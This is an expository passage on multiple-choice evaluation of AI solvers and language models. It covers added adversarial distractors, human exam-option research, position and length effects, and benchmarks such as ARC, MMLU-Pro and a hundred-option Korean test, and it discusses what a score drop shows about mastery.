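AristoRoBERTa's overall drop of 9.6 points is too large to be chance, but nobody has measured how many points a person would lose on the same questions. Under the mastery premise, someone who knows the science would lose almost none. Education researchers have studied the number of options in exam questions for decades, and their results fit the premise when the extra options are weak. Those results provide much less evidence about options chosen to be tempting.

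### Fewer options make little difference

Most exam writers offer four or five options, partly so that a weak student is less likely to guess correctly. In *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (2005), Michael Rodriguez pooled the results of 27 published articles to find out whether the extra options are worth having. According to the summary of that result in Rodriguez (2014), cutting four or five options to three had, on average, little or no effect on three measures.

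- Difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer a question correctly.
- Discrimination is how well a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.
- Reliability is how consistently the whole test ranks people.

The 2005 study recommends one correct option and two plausible wrong ones. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes the practical reason that "in most cases, only three are feasible".

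*Further Evidence Favoring Three-Option Items in Multiple-Choice Tests* reports that earlier studies found three-option questions slightly easier than their four-option versions, and no worse at separating stronger from weaker test-takers. Lucky guesses alone could explain the difference in difficulty. Someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score 70% on average with four options and about 73% with three.

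But *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) found a difference that guessing does not explain. Psychology students in two successive semesters took five tests of 50 questions each. The first class had four options per question and the second had three, and 144 of the 250 questions were otherwise identical. The second class did significantly better even after a correction for guessing. No student took both versions, so the second class may simply have been stronger. If it wasn't, the fourth option lowered scores by more than the reduction in lucky guesses.

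These comparisons all use questions with fewer than eight options. Most involve a fourth or fifth option that exam writers added to fill the place, and such options tend to be poor.

### Working distractors

Testing experts call a distractor "functioning" if a noticeable share of test-takers choose it. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, give the usual threshold as about 5%, except on questions that more than 90% of people answer correctly. Those questions are excepted because too few people answer them wrongly for every distractor to reach 5%. For example, if 92% of people choose the right option, three distractors share the other 8%.

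Many printed distractors don't work. In *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (1993), Haladyna and Downing counted working distractors in three testing programmes and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options, including the right answer. The human-written paediatrics questions described earlier had the same problem.

A wrong option usually tempts people only if it matches a mistake they are likely to make, and on many questions there are just one or two mistakes that people commonly make. In the question about separating iron filings from pepper, filter paper is a plausible wrong answer because people use it to separate some mixtures, but very few pupils would probably choose the voltmeter or the balance.

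Tarrant and Ware took 41 four-option nursing questions, removed the distractor that students had chosen least often in each, and compared the results of two successive year groups. Difficulty changed very little.

If 3% of people choose a wrong option, deleting it can raise the score on that question by at most 3 points, even if all of them switch to the right answer. Adding an option that 3% of people choose lowers the score by at most 3 points, provided the people who reject it answer as they would have without it. Four new options that nobody chooses don't lower the score at all. The drop in people's scores therefore depends on how many people pick the new options, and the number of options matters only if it changes how many do.

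The research on exam length gives the premise limited support, because people can usually ignore a weak extra option. Many of Aristo's extra options may be weak for a pupil, even though they were strong for AristoRoBERTa.

### Knowing the answer and half knowing it

Suppose a question asks which of Saturn's moons is the largest and offers Titan, Rhea, Mimas and Enceladus. A pupil who recalls Titan before looking for it in the list can ignore any number of other moons. Other pupils read the options and pick the most familiar name. Many of them also choose Titan, but adding a moon they find more familiar could change their answer.

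If Ganymede, which is larger than Titan but orbits Jupiter, is added to the options, a pupil who has heard that it is the largest moon in the solar system may switch to it. This pupil would have chosen Titan every time from the original list, so the new option can remove a reliable right answer. The guessing model accounts only for the loss of lucky ones.

In an invented class of 100 pupils, some answer a question by picking a familiar name. When a new version adds Ganymede and three obscure moons as wrong options, half of those pupils switch to Ganymede.

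| Pupils | Number | Expected right answers, four options | Expected right answers, eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Pick the most familiar name | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Guess blindly | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Whole class | 100 | 92.5 | 81.25 |

The class loses about 11 points, even though every pupil who knew the answer still gets it right. The guessing model predicts a loss of only 1.25 points from the original score of 92.5%.

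A class average can therefore fall by as much as Aristo's without contradicting the premise, which applies only to people who know the material. "People" is also too broad a group to compare with a solver, because pupils who know 95% of the answers and pupils who know 60% could have very different drops on the same questions. The averages in the 2005 meta-analysis don't separate pupils within a class who know the answer from those who don't, so they can't show that the pupils who know it are unaffected.

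### Wrong options that stay in memory

Extra options can also affect what people answer later. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, had students read non-fiction passages and then answer multiple-choice questions with two, four or six options. Later the students took a general knowledge test on which they had to supply the answers themselves and were warned not to guess.

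Students did much better on the later test when they had already seen a fact on the multiple-choice test. But the more wrong options they had read, the smaller this benefit was, and the more often they gave one of those options as the answer. These errors were probably not careless guesses, because the students had been warned against guessing. Some of them seem to have come to believe the wrong options.

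The effect of adding wrong options depends on the material. In Butler, Marsh and colleagues' *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, more wrong options improved later recall of unrelated word lists but worsened later recall of facts from prose, which school science resembles more closely. *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects of multiple-choice testing* (2008) found that telling people the right answers limits the harm.

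These experiments measure wrong answers on a later test, not lower scores on the first, so they don't test the mastery premise. They do show a problem with giving the same people both versions of Aristo's questions. Reading a question doesn't change a fixed solver, but a pupil who has taken the 8-way version may remember its distractors, or remember the right answer better, when taking the 4-way version. Taking the 4-way version first causes a similar problem.

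### The human score on QASC

The most relevant human result comes from QASC, whose 8-way questions also have borrowed wrong answers chosen to fool solvers. Khot and colleagues report that people scored 93.0% and their best model scored 73.2%. The paper doesn't state how many people took the test or who they were, and it gives no score for the same people on 4-way versions.

Without a human score on the 4-way versions, the 93% can't show how much the added options lowered human accuracy. The drop can't exceed 7 points, though, because nobody can score above 100% on the 4-way versions. The guessing model predicts a 4-way score of about 94%, a drop of 1 point, but tempting options may have lowered people's scores considerably more than that. The BERT solver with the better search lost 13.5 points on the development questions, so people probably lost less than it did.

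That comparison favors people, though, because the three-person check for second right answers also removed wrong options that had fooled a person. Khot and colleagues selected for options that fooled a model. The remaining wrong options were therefore hard for solvers, but none of the three people had chosen them.

An earlier check doesn't give a reliable value for the missing 4-way score. Before adding any distractors, Khot and colleagues had five people answer each of the 11,021 questions that their writers had produced. They dropped every question that at least two of the five answered wrongly or considered unanswerable, which left 7,660. Each remaining question had at most one failure, so people must have scored at least 80% on them. But that score is too high, because the same answers were used to remove the questions with the most failures.

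Khot and colleagues brought back some rejected questions by giving them seven new distractors. Judging by the sizes of the sets before and after, these made up roughly a quarter of the test questions that went to the three markers. They no longer had a usable 4-way version, so a matched comparison would need new 4-way versions, for example with three distractors picked at random from the seven.

In Si and colleagues' small human check of AdvRACE, people scored 4 to 6 points lower after the original wrong options were replaced, but the check did not test adding more wrong options.

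### What a human comparison for Aristo would need

Clark and colleagues say that one advantage of a standardised exam is that they can compare a machine with human students. They cite New York's standards for the original exam, under which 65% meets the standard and anything over 85% meets it "with distinction". Those thresholds apply to the whole exam, including the diagrams and written answers that Aristo skipped, and to the distractors that the examiners wrote. There is no human score for the 8-way questions, only Clark and colleagues' judgement that a person could easily rule out many of the new distractors.

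This judgement is plausible, but "many" is consistent with a large drop in score. A person who can dismiss three of the four new options still loses the point if the fourth convinces them. Even a well-informed person could lose points if some correct options are marked wrong.

A proper comparison would use three versions of each question: the original four options, those four plus four drawn at random from the pool, and those four plus the four that AristoRoBERTa rated highest. Each pupil should see a given question in only one version, because of the memory effects that Roediger and Marsh found. The versions can rotate between pupils, so that every question appears equally often in all three and every pupil answers some of each. A few practice questions with eight options, followed by the correct answers, would give pupils some of the familiarity that the solver gained from retraining.

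The choice of pupils matters as much as the choice of versions. One group should score close to the solver's 69.1% on the original questions, so that the pupils and the solver can lose a similar number of points. Another group should know the material very well, because the premise is about such pupils. A separate set of questions on the same topics, without answer options, could identify them without relying on the multiple-choice scores that the experiment is meant to explain.

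The experimenters should also record which option each pupil chooses. If pupils who do well on the open questions keep choosing the same added option, someone should check whether it is correct. If they rarely choose an added option but still do worse with eight options, the cause may be the longer list itself, for instance because they run out of time or patience.

The experiment doesn't have to be very large. Estimating how far a score falls from about 85%, to within 2 points either way, takes roughly 2,600 answers per version, or 13 answers to each of 200 questions. With three versions and 40 questions per pupil, that works out to 195 pupils in each group. The number actually needed would be somewhat different, because answers from the same pupil or to the same question are not independent.

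Even this design would favour the pupils over the solver, because the hardest distractors were chosen from the solver's mistakes and not the pupils'. A fourth version would correct this by having one group of pupils pick out the most convincing wrong answers in each pool. The experimenters would then add the four most popular to the questions for a different group. If those pupils also lost 10 points, a 10-point drop under adversarial selection would not distinguish the solver from people. If they lost points only on questions whose matching open versions they had failed, the premise would hold for people even against distractors chosen to fool them.

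## Testing language models that read all the options together

Most current language models read all the options before choosing one, as the pupils in such an experiment would with their eight. The model receives the question and options as one text and answers with a label such as C. A fixed solver that scores each option separately loses points only when a new distractor outscores the right answer, but a model that reads the options together can lose points in other ways, because each new option changes the text it uses to judge the old ones.

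### How a new option affects the old ones

Under joint reading, the score of option *i* depends on the whole list:

*sᵢ = f(q, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)*

Here *q* is the question and *a₁* to *aₙ* are the options in the order in which the model receives them. In this invented example, someone adds the iron nail to the question about separating iron filings from pepper:

| Option | Share with four options | Share with five options |
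|---|---|---|
| A. magnet (correct) | 50% | 36% |
| B. filter paper | 41% | 45% |
| C. triple-beam balance | 5% | 3% |
| D. voltmeter | 4% | 2% |
| E. iron nail (added) | – | 14% |

The model now gets the question wrong, but it chooses the filter paper, which was one of the original options. This couldn't happen if the model scored each option separately, because the filter paper would still score below the magnet whatever else was on the list.

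A new option can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. For instance, if it has the same number as another option but a different unit, the model may take the unit into account. So accuracy can rise when options are added, and the proof that Aristo's 8-way score equals its 104-way score doesn't apply.

Adversarial selection also becomes harder. A candidate's score depends on the other options, so the four candidates that mislead the model most when tried one at a time may not be the four that mislead it most together. There are 3,921,225 ways to pick four candidates from 100, far too many to try for every question.

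The list itself can also matter, because a model may favour certain positions or labels when it is unsure, and eight options take up more text than four. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) added five or ten plausible distractors to ten-option questions and left the questions unchanged. With more options, the activity in a model's last layer became concentrated in fewer of its internal numbers, which they interpret as a sign of difficulty. But they saw the same change when they gave models longer background texts, so some of the effect may come from length alone. They measured only internal activity in this experiment, so it doesn't show how many answers changed.

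A drop in a joint-reading model's score therefore combines the appeal of the new distractors with the effects of position, labels and length.

### Separating the distractors from the list

Shuffling the options removes the effect of position on the average score. A model that always picks the first option when unsure will still do so, but if the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, this habit scores the same on average as guessing at random.

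Eltahir and colleagues describe a stricter method, which gives the model every rotation of the list and counts a question as right only if the model answers correctly every time. The chance of passing by luck is then 1 in 256 with four options and less than 1 in 16 million with eight, so lucky guesses almost disappear from both versions. The drawback is that a model has to be right eight times on the longer version and only four times on the shorter one.

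Repeated sampling means testing each question many times, with different distractors and in a different order each time, and averaging the results. If the distractors are fixed, as in Aristo's test, only the order can vary.

To control for length, experimenters can pad the 4-way version with irrelevant text until it is as long as the 8-way version. Padding doesn't add options, though, so a better control might be to add obviously wrong options, such as city names. When Song and Park replaced all the distractors in 1,000 ARC questions with city names, the average score of three small models rose from 91.4% to 99.7%. A test could compare scores on the four original options plus four city names with scores on the four originals plus four tempting distractors. Both lists would have eight options, so the difference in score would come mainly from the content of the added options.

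Even city names need checking when used as distractors. Song and Park examined 30 questions, drawn from four test sets, that models still got wrong when the distractors were city names. In 21 of them, the city names caused the error, usually because the question asked which option was *not* something and a city was also a correct answer.

### ARC scores since 2019

The three models that averaged 91.4% have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Song and Park ran them on a local machine. Even so, the models' average is higher than Aristo's 2019 score on either part of ARC. The best models in *Check The Scoreboard* score about 98%, so Aristo's scores are now of historical interest.

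Part of the rise since 2019 comes from the switch to joint reading. Borchmann tested two generations of the same model family on the Challenge Set with both methods:

| Model | Separate scoring | Joint reading | Score published by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2% | 91.3% | 92.9% |

The published scores rose by 35.5 points from one generation to the next. When both models were tested the same way, the improvement was 6.8 points with separate scoring and 11.7 with joint reading. Borchmann concludes that the developers changed methods between the two models without saying so. Llama 3's score with separate scoring is almost the same as Aristo's 64.3%, although Aristo had been fine-tuned on science questions and Llama 3 was a general model.

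High scores on ARC may partly reflect clues in the answer options. When Song and Park masked every word of the question, their three models averaged 40.5%, against a chance level of 25%. AristoRoBERTa scored 38% in a separate answer-only test. Scores as high as 98% also leave little room to tell strong models apart, which is one reason researchers have turned to harder tests with more answer options.

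### From four options to ten

MMLU, the set of exam questions on 57 subjects, had the same problem by 2024, when the leading models scored between 86% and 88%. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presented a harder version with 12,032 questions, 83% of which have ten options. Models scored 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU, and the best, GPT-4o, got 72.6%.

It is tempting to put this drop down to the six extra options, but the questions changed too:

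1. Eight small language models answered the MMLU questions, and the researchers removed the 5,886 that more than four of the models got right.
2. They added harder questions from a science website and two collections of university-level problems.
3. GPT-4-Turbo wrote further distractors to bring each question up to ten options.
4. Experts removed faulty questions and options, with help from another language model that looked for distractors that might be correct.

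Removing easy questions lowers a model's score even when no distractors are added. Suppose a model gets 87 of 100 questions right, and 40 of those 87 are easy ones that the filter removes. It got 47 of the remaining 60 right, or 78%. This 9-point drop doesn't measure how well the model answers when given more options.

The expert review also found 2,266 cases in which a plausible distractor was actually correct, most of them in the questions from MMLU.

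A fair comparison gives a model the same questions with shorter and longer lists of options. Even then, the score can drop a lot just because lucky guesses become rarer. For example, a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest at random would be expected to score 64% with ten options if it scores 80% with two.

### One hundred options

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tests models on Korean spelling rather than science. A model reads a list of Korean sentences and has to find the only one with a spelling or spacing error, so the distractors are all correct sentences. Lee and Son kept the right answers fixed and varied only the distractors.

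The sentences come from South Korea's national language institute. To check them, Lee and Son ran three spell-checking programs and kept a sentence only if all three agreed on whether it contained an error. They also removed cases where Korean usage allows two forms. This should leave few wrongly marked options, although all three programs can make the same mistake.

They chose 30 sentences with errors as targets and tested each in lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. For every target and list length they ran 1,000 trials, each with a new random draw of distractors in a new order, which gave 30,000 answers per model at each length. They repeated everything with two pools of distractors. The easier pool contains only simpler sentences, judged mainly by length and number of clauses, and the harder pool contains sentences of all levels.

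| Model | Easier pool, 4 options | Easier pool, 100 options | Harder pool, 4 options | Harder pool, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X 4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 82.7% instead of 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.)

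The lower chance of a lucky guess explains very little of the worst results. The guessing model predicts that EXAONE's score would fall from 81.2% with four options to about 75% with 100, but it fell to 14.0%. The score with four options also doesn't show which models will keep scoring well as options are added. In the harder pool, HyperCLOVA X Think scored higher than A.X 4.0 with four options but 35 points lower with 100.

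The choice of distractors mattered as much as their number. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99.0% with 100 options from the easier pool. With only three distractors, EXAONE scored almost 19 points lower when they came from the harder pool than when they came from the easier one.

#### Early positions

In the harder pool with 100 options, HyperCLOVA X Think picked one of the first 20 sentences about 70% of the time, and EXAONE did so about 60% of the time. The two Gemini models and A.X 4.0 did not favour the early options. Some of the drop in score for the two weakest models therefore comes from the position of the right answer, not only from how tempting the other sentences were.

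Shuffling didn't spread the right answers quite evenly. In the easier pool, Gemini 3 Pro found the right sentence 99% of the time, yet only 12% of its answers were among the first 20 options. About 12% of the right answers must therefore have been there, compared with 20% in an even spread. A model that favours early positions scores lower with this imbalance than it would with an even spread. Lee and Son's measure of position bias allows for this by comparing a model's choices with the actual positions of the right answers. By that measure, HyperCLOVA X Think still chose the first ten options 53 percentage points too often, and EXAONE 31 points too often.

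#### Length

A list of 100 sentences from the harder pool takes up about 3,100 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes), compared with about 285 for a list of four. To test whether length alone caused the drop, Lee and Son lengthened the lists of four to between 1,900 and 2,700 tokens by adding irrelevant material before or after the task. They used Korean prose about astronomy, an English translation of it, rows of symbols and a meaningless numbered list.

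Padding left the general pattern largely unchanged, so Lee and Son attribute the drop mainly to the difficulty of picking one sentence from many similar ones. The control is less conclusive for individual models. With 100 options from the easier pool, English padding in the worse of its two positions lowered HyperCLOVA X Think's score by 48 points. Other types of padding did much less harm in the same setting, so the content of the extra text can evidently matter more than its length.

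#### Thirty sentences

Thousands of trials make the scores precise for these 30 targets, but not for Korean spelling errors in general. For Gemini 3 Pro with 100 options from the harder pool, the 95% interval is about 83% to 88% if only the distractors and their order vary. Allowing for a different choice of targets widens it to between 77% and 94%. Repeated sampling reduces only the uncertainty from the draw of distractors, so reducing the rest would require more questions.

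### Medical questions with one to four distractors

The effect of each extra distractor can be seen even in short lists. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on three sets of medical questions. They started with the right answer and one distractor, picked at random from the question's original ones, then added more until all were included. They wrote no new distractors, so the full list has the same options as the original exam question.

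Each extra distractor lowered every model's accuracy on all three sets. The table shows the results for MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and the accuracy the guessing model predicts from the score with one distractor.

| | 1 distractor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 76.6% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 57.4% |
| Predicted from guessing | – | 68.8% | 64.9% | 62.6% |
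| GPT-5.2 | 95.5% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Predicted from guessing | – | 94.0% | 93.3% | 92.8% |

The study doesn't correct for chance, which falls from 50% with two options to 20% with five. Fewer lucky guesses could account for about 14 of the 19 points that the average model lost, and for about half of GPT-5.2's 5-point loss. The effect of guessing also explains why the first additional distractor lowered scores the most on average, since going from two options to three removes more lucky guesses than going from four to five.

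The drop in score also depended on the kind of question. When the number of distractors rose from one to three, GPT-5.2's score fell by only 3.3 points on MedQA but by 11.5 on real cases from a medical journal, which ask what a doctor should do next. Letting the models write out their reasoning before answering did not make them more resistant to extra distractors.

### The model, the task and the distractors

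On some tasks, adding options makes almost no difference for some models. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 school maths problems with either 5 or 11 options, the last of which was always "Something else". GPT-4o and two Llama models showed no significant change. GPT-4o scored about a point higher with 11 options when the right answer was equally likely to be in any position, while Gemma 7B lost 12 points.

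A likely reason is that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem first and then look for it in the list, in which case the number of other options doesn't matter. On 300 puzzles that required deductions from short stories, all five models' scores differed significantly with the length of the list, and were generally higher with the shorter one.

But the options can influence a calculation too. GPT-3.5 scored 83.7% on the five-option maths problems when the right number was listed, but only 16.7% when it was missing and the correct choice was "Something else". Models often picked the number closest to their own result. This leads a model that has made a small error to the right answer, unless a distractor matches its wrong result.

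The drop in score on science and other exam questions varies with both the model and the test. Eltahir and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and combined the options of several questions on related topics into one list, as they had done with questions about long articles. The models answered with little or no written reasoning.

| Model | GPQA, 4 options | GPQA, 20 options | MMLU-Pro, original options | MMLU-Pro, combined list of up to 30 |
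|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.1% | 37.6% | 72.5% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1% | 29.9% | 42.4% | 31.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro, and Gemma 3 12B lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Eltahir and colleagues don't interpret differences of less than 3 points, so neither model had a measurable drop. Gemini was right about nine times in ten, but Gemma scored not far above chance on the original questions and so had few right answers to lose. A small drop is therefore hard to interpret without the model's original score.

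The starting score doesn't determine the drop either. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B started 4 points apart, but Gemma lost almost 21 points and gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than 8.

Scores also depend on where the distractors come from. On the RACE reading exams, five models averaged 89.1% with the original options. With lists of 16 options combined from several questions, they averaged 71.6% when the questions were about the same passage and 77.5% when they were about different passages. Options about the same passage are presumably more tempting, though some may also be right. Language models checked the combined lists for the questions on long articles and flagged a possible second right answer for 7.5% of those questions.

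A model's choices can show how much of its drop in score comes from the added options. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost about 4 points on the long articles. When it picked one of a question's own four options from the combined list, it was right 90.2% of the time, close to its original 91.6%, so most of its loss came from choosing options that belonged to other questions rather than from judging the original four differently.

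Aristo's test picked distractors by the tested model's own ratings, but none of these recent tests does. Lee and Son drew theirs at random, CLEAR used the exam's own distractors, and Eltahir and colleagues included every option from the related questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash's small loss on MMLU-Pro thus shows that it can handle about 20 extra options that were not chosen to fool it. A search aimed at its particular weaknesses might find four that lower its score far more.

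## What a small drop shows about mastery, and what other tests add

A steady score, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash's on MMLU-Pro, makes it tempting to conclude that the model knows the material. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a solver has mastery of the material, adding wrong options changes its score very little.
2. Adding wrong options changed this solver's score very little.
3. So this solver has mastery of the material.

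The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because solvers without mastery may also have steady scores. Similarly, most people with a fever don't have measles, even if everyone with measles has a fever.

Clark and colleagues assert only the first premise, but it is easy to infer the conclusion from it. Eltahir and colleagues make a similar inference. They prove that a model that recognises the right answer keeps its score when options from other questions are added, as long as none of those options is also right. They then find small drops for the best models and conclude that strong models "mostly recognize their answers". That may be true, but the proof does not show that a model with a steady score must recognise the right answers.

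### Other causes of a small drop

A small drop in score doesn't always show mastery. A solver can keep its score because it has learned to spot the added options, as may have happened in Si and colleagues' reading test. Distractors chosen to fool a solver may no longer fool it after retraining. Some distractors are weak from the start, such as "eastern" offered as the name of a month. And a solver with a low starting score, like Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, has few right answers to lose.

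How much a small drop should raise confidence in mastery depends on how often solvers without mastery have one too. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

*odds of mastery after the test = odds before × P(small drop | mastery) / P(small drop | no mastery)*

A small drop in score is much stronger evidence of mastery when the test has ruled out other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver has a 50% chance of mastery before the test, and that a solver with mastery has a small drop 95% of the time. If a solver without mastery would have one 60% of the time, seeing a small drop raises the probability of mastery to 61%. If fresh, carefully checked distractors cut that 60% to 10%, the probability rises to 90%.

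### When a drop counts against mastery

The reverse argument is valid. If mastery keeps a score steady and the score falls a lot, the solver lacks mastery. But mastery keeps a score steady only if the added options are truly wrong. If a question asks what conducts electricity and "an iron nail" is added as a wrong answer, a solver can lose a point for knowing that iron conducts. The drop must also exclude lost lucky guesses, because they never reflected knowledge. For models that read all the options together, it must also exclude points lost because of the length or order of the list.

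AristoRoBERTa got 30.9% of the questions in this test wrong before anyone added an option. The altered search caused some of those errors, but they were already enough to show that it hadn't mastered the whole subject. The added options are more useful for judging how many of its right answers came from knowing the science. Before retraining, it lost over 40 of its 69 right answers per hundred questions when those options were added. Except where an option was wrongly marked, it had got those questions right only because the examiners had offered easier wrong answers.

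Even so, a wrong choice may reveal less about a language model than it would about a person. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws on studies of the inner workings of language models to argue that many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, produce each output. A model can therefore have a sound procedure for a question and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms override it. But the paper also holds that understanding requires sound mechanisms to control the output, so by its standard a model that distractors often mislead still falls short of understanding.

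### "Some blind spots"

Clark and colleagues conclude that Aristo performs well but has "some blind spots that can be artificially uncovered" with adversarial methods.

This is a fair reading of the retrained solver's results, though "some" is an understatement for the original solver. The retrained solver answered 59.5% of the 8-way questions correctly, far above guessing, and still made mistakes that a pupil would probably avoid. The word "artificially" is also fair, since no examiner would offer "trench" as a name for the condition of the air. A blind spot that no exam exposes doesn't matter to someone who only wants to pass the exam. It matters more to someone who wants to rely on the solver elsewhere, where nobody has picked the wrong answers to be manageable.

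In their 2019 preprint, Clark and colleagues claimed mastery of the exam task, not of science. They held that a machine that has fully understood a textbook should meet a much higher standard and be able to write short and long answers, design an experiment, explain its answers, discuss them with a user, and learn from an expert's corrections. They described these abilities as largely beyond the technology of the time.

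### What exams for people leave out

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to the exams themselves. As Clark and colleagues summarise his argument, exams written for people don't test what people find easy. An examiner has no reason to ask whether pepper stays in a bowl when someone lifts out a magnet, because every pupil would get it right. A program could lack this knowledge and still score above 90%.

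Adding distractors only partly answers the objection. Options such as "add heat" do test whether a solver can reject an answer that people find obviously wrong. But the questions themselves don't change, so they still leave out everything the examiners took for granted.

In the final version of their article, Clark and colleagues respond to Davis with probes, sets of questions that each test one basic skill. Without training on the probes, Aristo scored 94% on negation, 67.1% on polarity and 6% on counting.

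The negation score is a good reply to Davis, because it shows that Aristo had learned a basic skill without practising on that probe. The polarity score is harder to judge. In the preprint, polarity means the direction of an effect, as in a question about whether sunscreen with a lower protection factor protects for a longer or shorter time. If the probe questions also have two options, 67.1% is what a solver would score by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest.

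The counting score supports Davis's view. Random guessing would score above 6% on questions with 16 or fewer options, so Aristo must have chosen wrong answers more often than chance. Its unfamiliarity with the questions may partly explain this. Inoculation with a few counting questions would help show whether Aristo lacked the skill or just needed practice.

### A ranking is enough

A solver can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ranking the right option above the others, even if it gives that option a low score and can't produce or explain the answer.

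In the first invented example, about iron filings and pepper, the solver chooses the filter paper if someone deletes the magnet from the four original options. The filter paper's score is still 2.5, but its share rises from 17% to 74%. The solver now seems nearly as confident in a wrong answer as it was in the right one. Adding the same number to every score wouldn't change the shares, so the shares can't show whether any option is good.

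AristoRoBERTa can only rank answers, because it outputs just a number for each option. Language models that write text can also produce answers, but Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that picking an answer and producing one are separate skills. They estimate that more than 90% of people's requests to chatbots call for writing, code or explanations, which multiple-choice tests measure poorly.

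Judging options one by one can be harder than choosing among them. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models had moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions about concepts such as distance, but low consistency on yes/no versions.

### Showing only the options

For their answer-only test, Clark and colleagues trained a new copy of AristoRoBERTa on only the answer options from the original questions, without the retrieved sentences, and tested it on input of the same kind. The table compares its scores with the drops in score caused by adding distractors.

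| Test questions | Score from options alone | Right answers lost without the question | Drop with added distractors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 exams | 38.5% | 56.7% | 11.0 |
| Grade 8 exams | 37.8% | 56.3% | 2.5 |
| Grade 12 exams | 47.9% | 41.2% | 17.3 |
| ARC Easy Set | 36.2% | 55.9% | 8.4 |
| ARC Challenge Set | 35.9% | 44.7% | 7.8 |
| All | 37.1% | 48.5% | 9.6 |

(Weighting the separate scores by the number of questions gives an overall score of 37.9%, slightly higher than the published 37.1%.)

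Clark and colleagues consider these scores low enough to show that the exams contain few patterns that give the answer away. After correction for guessing, a score of 37.1% is equivalent to knowing about 16% of the answers, so most of the full solver's right answers depended on the question or the retrieved text.

The Grade 12 exams have both the highest score from options alone, which Clark and colleagues link to their longer answers, and the largest drop with added distractors. Both results could have the same cause. Right answers on these exams may have a recognisable look that a solver relies on, and borrowed distractors would share it. Five sets of questions are too few to establish this, and the Grade 12 distractors may instead be more tempting because they probably all come from biology.

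The test shows which patterns a solver could learn, but not whether the full solver uses them. It is also harder to interpret for newer models. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models with no special training only the answer options from 1,000 ARC questions, and GPT-5 scored 55.7%.

The researchers then analysed 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models had written before answering, and found shallow tricks in some of them. One question asks which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. The trick no longer worked when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

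In other cases the models worked out what the question probably was and answered that. A model's guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time when it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Reconstructing a science question from four possible answers takes some knowledge of science, so a high answer-only score doesn't always mean a model relied on shallow cues. But Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answer.

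Longer lists of options don't necessarily contain fewer clues to the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from the options alone, without seeing the questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and chance is about 10%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the machine-written distractors in MMLU-Pro make the right answer easier to spot. A model that has learned such clues could keep a steady score on longer lists without any greater mastery of the subject.

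### Examining 30 wrong answers

A solver's errors can show whether it lacked information or failed to use it. In 17 of the 30 AristoRoBERTa errors that Clark and colleagues examined, no retrieved text supported the right answer, so better search might have corrected some of them. In the other 13, the solver chose a wrong answer even though at least one retrieved sentence supported the right one, which is stronger evidence against mastery. With only 30 errors, though, the true share without supporting text could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

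The analysis also covers only questions the solver got wrong, so it can't show how often the solver got questions right without supporting text. It also leaves out the added distractors. Examining 30 questions that the solver got right with four options and wrong with eight would show much more about its weaknesses. For each one, a person could check whether the chosen distractor is wrong, whether the retrieved text favours it, and whether it merely shares words with the question.

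### Taking the right answer away

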